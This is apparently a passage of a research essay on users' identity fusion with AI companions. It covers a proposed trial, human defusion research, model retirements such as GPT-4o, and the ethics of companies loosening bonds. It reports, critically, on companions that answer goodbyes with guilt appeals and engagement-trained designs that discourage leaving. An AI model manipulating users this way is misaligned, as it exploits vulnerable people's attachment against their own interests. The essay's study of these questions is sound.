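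Average effects can also hide large changes in a few people, who may account for the behaviour that makes fusion worth studying. An average rise of six points in sadness could mean that everyone became slightly sadder, or that one person in ten rose by sixty points and nobody else changed. Kirk and colleagues tested whether the most companion-like condition had stronger effects on particular groups, such as heavy AI users or religious people, but none of the 104 tests gave a reliable result. Those tests would still miss a small number of strongly affected people who had nothing obvious in common.

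### An experiment that would settle it

A better trial would change one kind of language at a time while keeping the companion equally friendly. It could start with recognition and need, the two features most central to fusion theory.

Before the trial, participants would describe how they see themselves, including their faults. Half would then get a companion that recognised those traits, and the other half would get one that offered general praise. Within each half, one third of the companions would sometimes say that the user made them stronger, another third would kindly say that they had no such needs, and the rest wouldn't raise the subject. Comparing the first two groups with the third would show whether claims of need raise fusion, whether denials lower it, or both.

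The researchers should train a separate steering vector for each feature if they can, since users might talk a prompted companion out of its role. They would also have to keep the companion from using the questionnaire's wording. If Eli tells Nora every evening that she makes it strong, she may agree with "I make Eli strong" because she has heard it so often.

Participants would talk to the companion for at least four weeks and complete a revised fusion scale, the IOS scale and an attachment questionnaire at the start, middle and end. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, the study would need about 390 people in each. Testing claims of need with three groups would therefore require about 1,170 people to finish. If a tenth dropped out, as in the five-day trial, the researchers would have to recruit about 1,300.

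At the end, participants would learn that the companion was due for deletion. They would then choose whether to give up money to have it preserved where they could not access it, the same £15 choice as in the feedback experiment proposed earlier. The researchers would need to exclude people in crisis and explain afterwards that the companion's claims of need were scripted.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
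|---|---|
| Closeness rises, but fusion and payments don't | The language makes people feel close without fusing them |
| Fusion scores rise, but payments don't | Participants have learned to describe the bond in the companion's terms |
| Payments rise, but fusion scores don't | Participants feel sorry for the companion |
| Fusion and payments both rise, and fusion predicts payments better than closeness and attachment do | The language raises fusion |

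Kirk's team has already collected some behavioural data that could help with the design, and plans to publish it separately. Each week, participants discussed with the AI whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity. If warm models persuaded people to give more to a cause unrelated to the AI, a payment to save a companion could partly reflect general persuasion. The new trial would also need a charity option, to test whether claims of need made people more generous to the companion in particular.

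## Can fusion be loosened once it has formed?

Fusion can weaken, but researchers have had more success lowering how fused people feel at a given moment than weakening the lasting bond. Nobody appears to have tried to loosen fusion with an AI, although companies change or end users' bonds with AI companions whenever they retire a model. Research on people gives some idea of which methods might work and which might backfire.

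### From "irrevocable" to resilient

The original theory of 2012 described fusion as irrevocable. Swann and colleagues argued that someone whose personal self is bound up with a group could hardly renounce it without renouncing part of herself. She would also have to rebuild the relationships and habits that depended on the group. Some evidence supported this view, as strongly fused people's fusion scores, taken months apart, correlated between .54 and .62.

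These correlations show that people who were more fused than others at first tended to remain so later. They don't show that fusion stayed high, since the correlation would be a perfect 1 even if everyone's score fell by two points.

For *Do historic threats to the group diminish identity fusion and its correlates?*, Vázquez, Gómez and Swann (2017) measured 126 students' fusion with Spain a month before the public learned that the king's daughter and her husband were involved in a corruption case. In the week after the news, 114 of them answered again, some after reading and writing about the scandal. Average fusion fell from 1.69 to 1.51 on a scale from 0 to 6, but the students' ranking hardly changed (a correlation of .87). Reading and writing about the scandal had the largest effect on students who had been more fused to begin with, lowering their scores by about half a point. It did not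 make students less willing to fight and die for Spain or more willing to change nationality.

Two further studies, of separatist efforts in a Spanish region, found damage only to people's feelings about the country as a whole, not to their feelings about fellow Spaniards. Vázquez and colleagues suggest that people separated their annoyance with politicians from their view of ordinary citizens, much as some companion users blame the company but not the persona.

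The finding about willingness to fight and die is weaker than it sounds. The researchers measured willingness only after the events, so they could compare people who had been reminded of the scandal with people who hadn't, but couldn't check whether anyone's willingness had fallen. The more fused students also scored only about 2.9, just below the middle of the scale.

Experiments give clearer evidence of cause. In the first of six studies in *Why people abandon groups* (2019), Gómez, Vázquez and colleagues asked each of 370 Spaniards to describe two actions by their country that had made them question their bond with it, two encounters with other Spaniards that had done the same, or two ordinary trips to work or university. Some participants then completed the usual fusion scale, which measures lasting ("trait") fusion. Others completed a version with "Right now" added to each statement,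 which measures momentary ("state") fusion.

People who had recalled either kind of disappointment averaged about 1.8 on momentary fusion, and those who had recalled a trip averaged 2.74. Lasting fusion didn't reliably differ between the groups. In later studies, lower fusion helped explain why disappointed people were less willing to act for the group. (Swann and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that raising fusion increases willingness to fight and die, but its experiments lowered fusion.) The experiment can't show whether repeated disappointments would eventually weaken lasting fusion.

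Swann and colleagues now say that "irrevocable" was too strong and that fusion is resilient. The 2024 experiments on feeling understood raised lasting fusion, but Swann and colleagues expect lowering it to be harder, because people dislike losses more than they enjoy gains. They also note that the ranking of participants stayed stable in those data, but the correlations were only .39 and .43, so many people changed rank.

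### How long does fusion from a crisis last?

Fusion that comes from shared suffering seems to fade, even when the suffering continues. For *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever*, Bautista, Fregenal and colleagues (2025) surveyed Spaniards about their country every November from 2017 to 2022, 22,826 people in all.

| Year | Average fusion with Spain (0–6) | Stage of the pandemic |
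|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2.32 | Before |
| 2018 | 2.26 | Before |
| 2019 | 2.31 | Before |
| 2020 | 2.72 | First year |
| 2021 | 2.43 | Subsiding |
| 2022 | 2.21 | Restrictions over |

The team also asked 1,479 Ukrainians to show their fusion with Ukraine by dragging two circles together on a screen, scored from 0 (no overlap) to 1. The average was 0.71 shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion, 0.89 during the initial offensive and 0.72 eight months later, with the war still going on. Fusion with democracy also rose and then fell (0.65, 0.77 and 0.60).

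Each survey questioned different people, so none of this shows that any individual's fusion rose and then faded. The share of women in the Ukrainian samples also rose from 26% in the first survey to 45% in the last. Bautista and colleagues concede that the low Spanish averages may reflect a weak connection to the country rather than fusion.

In an experiment meant to establish cause, 423 students recalled either the hardest months of the pandemic or an ordinary trip. Those who recalled the pandemic were more fused with Spain (2.59 against 2.37). The paper reports this difference as highly significant, but its averages and spreads imply a result that narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance, so one of the figures is probably wrong.

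If a user became fused with an AI companion while it helped her through a frightening illness, the bond might weaken after she recovered, unless their daily conversations sustained it. A threatened shutdown could temporarily raise fusion, since users would go through the crisis together. A survey taken during a protest like #Keep4o might therefore measure fusion at its peak, and researchers would need to survey the same users again a year later.

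### Making Eli less personal

Swann and colleagues speculate that three strategies could bring about defusion. Reduction weakens a person's ties to the target, removal separates the person from it, and replacement substitutes another target. Most of their evidence comes from terrorists and gang members, whose groups have little in common with a companion app.

Swann and colleagues give Mosab Hassan Yousef, a Hamas fighter, as an example of weakening fusion. He became disillusioned when he saw the leadership hurting the group's own members. But criticism from outside can backfire. In a 2020 study they cite, messages attacking extremist groups' legitimacy increased support for those groups among the people most at risk of radicalisation. Swann and colleagues suspect that the source of the criticism matters. The Spaniards in the 2019 experiments recalled their own disappointments, while in the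 2020 study someone else, such as an imam or a defector, delivered the message. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Suppose an AI companion, Eli, gradually stops using pet names, talks less about feelings and ends conversations sooner. If its user, Nora, decides for herself that Eli isn't what she thought, fusion theory predicts that the bond will weaken. If she blames the company for the change, she may defend Eli instead, as she might if Eli suddenly turned cold. Nobody appears to have tested how gradual change affects an established bond.

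A slow, unannounced change to a companion might also keep users trying to repair it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analysed about 800 Reddit posts, drawn from 86,551 that a language model had flagged in five communities as possibly describing the end of a bond with an AI. Users who thought the change was reversible kept trying to fix it. One repeatedly fed old conversations and letters into the system, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again", and wrote, "I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain". Nora could easily mistake Eli's growing coldness for a fault she ought to be able to correct.

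A planned ending might avoid this. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) suggest companions that become more independent over time, act as if they want longer periods alone, or reach the end of a story. They mention the Tamagotchi, a 1990s digital pet. Children were distressed when neglected pets died, but some well-kept pets found a partner and left home.

An ending like that might suit a fused user, who could feel that she had made Eli strong enough to leave. It would also mislead her, because no Eli would be living happily somewhere else.

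### Switching Eli off

Evidence on whether fusion can be loosened is mixed. In *Willingness to sacrifice among convicted Islamist terrorists versus violent gang members*, researchers asked prisoners how fused they were with their main group now and how fused they had been at sentencing, on average more than four and a half years earlier. Gang members reported a sharp fall, but jihadists reported no change in their fusion with Muslims. The answers about sentencing depend on memory, and gang members may have wanted to appear reformed.

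Destroying a group doesn't necessarily end the bond. After Sri Lanka defeated the Tamil Tigers in 2009, former fighters who stayed in touch with one another held more extreme views than those who didn't.

By analogy, an abrupt shutdown should loosen Nora's fusion if she accepts that Eli is gone and has nobody with whom to keep the bond alive. Both conditions are hard to meet, because a user can copy a persona, unlike a battalion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were already building their own versions before the model's retirement in February 2026. If Eli stands for a value, shutting it down may do even less, since Nora can still hold that value afterward.

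The Tamil Tiger evidence suggests that users who stay in forums about a lost companion would remain more fused with it than users who leave. But closing the forums would take away human support when users need it.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who saw a loss as final tended to look back on the relationship, accept that it was over and move on. This suggests that a clear ending is better than an uncertain one, although people who had moved on completely had little reason to keep posting. But a clear ending can still hurt, and users of the companion app Soulmate held digital funerals when it closed. Knox and colleagues hypothesise that suddenly losing a companion that someone relies on for therapy could contribute to suicide.

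Companies have begun to make model retirements easier on users. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users about two weeks' notice before retiring GPT-4o. Business customers could use it in customised chatbots until 3 April, seven weeks longer than ordinary subscribers, according to OpenAI's help page. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to keep the weights (the numbers that define a model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic retired that model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, without promising to do the same for other models. Anthropic also offers people who valued an old model "on a personal level" guidance on adapting to new ones.

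Anthropic's reasons for these policies include safety and the possible welfare of its models. The company doesn't present the policies as a way to loosen bonds, and their effect on a fused user is hard to predict. Knowing that the company has stored Eli's model might reassure Nora, or it might give her a reason to keep campaigning for Eli's return.

### Finding Nora something else

Swann and colleagues consider replacement the most attractive strategy because it leaves people with something to support them. Yousef joined a Christian Bible group after leaving Hamas, and many former terrorists say they cut their ties when they started families. In Britain, the Twinning Project tries to shift prisoners' fusion from gangs to a local football club.

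*Identity fusion can foster intergroup trust and willingness to cooperate* compares defusion to taking away a person's secure base and suggests that it could harm relations with other groups. This is a reason for Nora to build friendships before weakening her bond with Eli.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues have designed mock-ups of companions that would try to loosen fusion. One is a cloud whose limited lifespan is clear from the start. Others help users practise difficult conversations in clearly marked role-play, or end once users have learned skills for relationships with people. These are illustrations meant to start a discussion, so it isn't known whether such companions would loosen a bond.

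They might even strengthen fusion. If Eli coaches Nora until she dares to join a choir, she has a new reason to say "I am strong because of Eli". Help from a counsellor or a friend wouldn't have this drawback. Nora also risks reaching out to people who reject her, and ending up with neither the choir nor Eli.

OpenAI offered users newer models, with settings for warmth and enthusiasm, as a substitute for GPT-4o. This may ease the loss, but it replaces one possible target of fusion with another that the company can also withdraw.

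Swann and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes be better to leave fusion alone and change what it leads people to do, for instance by making them feel less threatened. A company could stop Eli from claiming to be in danger, explain exactly what will happen to Eli, and give Nora a way to object. She might then remain fused with Eli without doing anything drastic.

### Who has the right to loosen the bond?

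Suppose the company decides that Nora is too close to Eli and quietly makes Eli duller. Nora is an adult who chose this bond, and she may know better than the company what it does for her. Even if she ends up better off, the company would be manipulating her, because it would be changing her feelings by a method that works only while she doesn't know about it.

One reply is that the company helped create the bond, so leaving it alone isn't neutral. Knox and colleagues argue that commercial incentives and training for engagement can produce companions that discourage people from leaving. They cite research in which companions often responded to a goodbye by trying to make the user feel guilty or hinting at what they would miss. They also distinguish what people want now from what they want to want, as when a smoker wants a cigarette but wishes to quit. Giving Nora the version of Eli she asks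 for tonight may not serve her longer-term wishes.

This reply supports a duty for the company to repair what it did, but it doesn't justify doing so in secret. The company can remove the guilt appeals, tell users it has done so, and offer a gradual ending to anyone who wants one. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a married man who role-played as a prince guarded by a female knight. He realised how much time he was spending in that world and uninstalled the app, which left him feeling empty. He had already decided to leave, and a gradual ending might have made leaving easier.

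Users seemed to get more closure from endings they chose than from endings companies imposed. This doesn't prove that having a choice helped, because people who choose to leave may already be readier to let go.

Governments have started to regulate these bonds. China's measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*), and Just Security calls them an attempt to regulate attachment directly. An earlier draft required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence and to intervene in cases of "extreme emotions or addiction" (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). It also barred emotional companionship services from making conversations hard to leave.

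The rule about leaving protects the user's choice, so it is easy to defend. The duty to intervene is harder to defend because it requires a company that profits from a bond to judge when the bond has become too strong. How the company intervenes also matters a lot. The draft's examples included reminders that the user is talking to an AI and suggestions to take a break. Nora could see these and argue with them or ignore them, which she couldn't do with a hidden change to Eli's personality.
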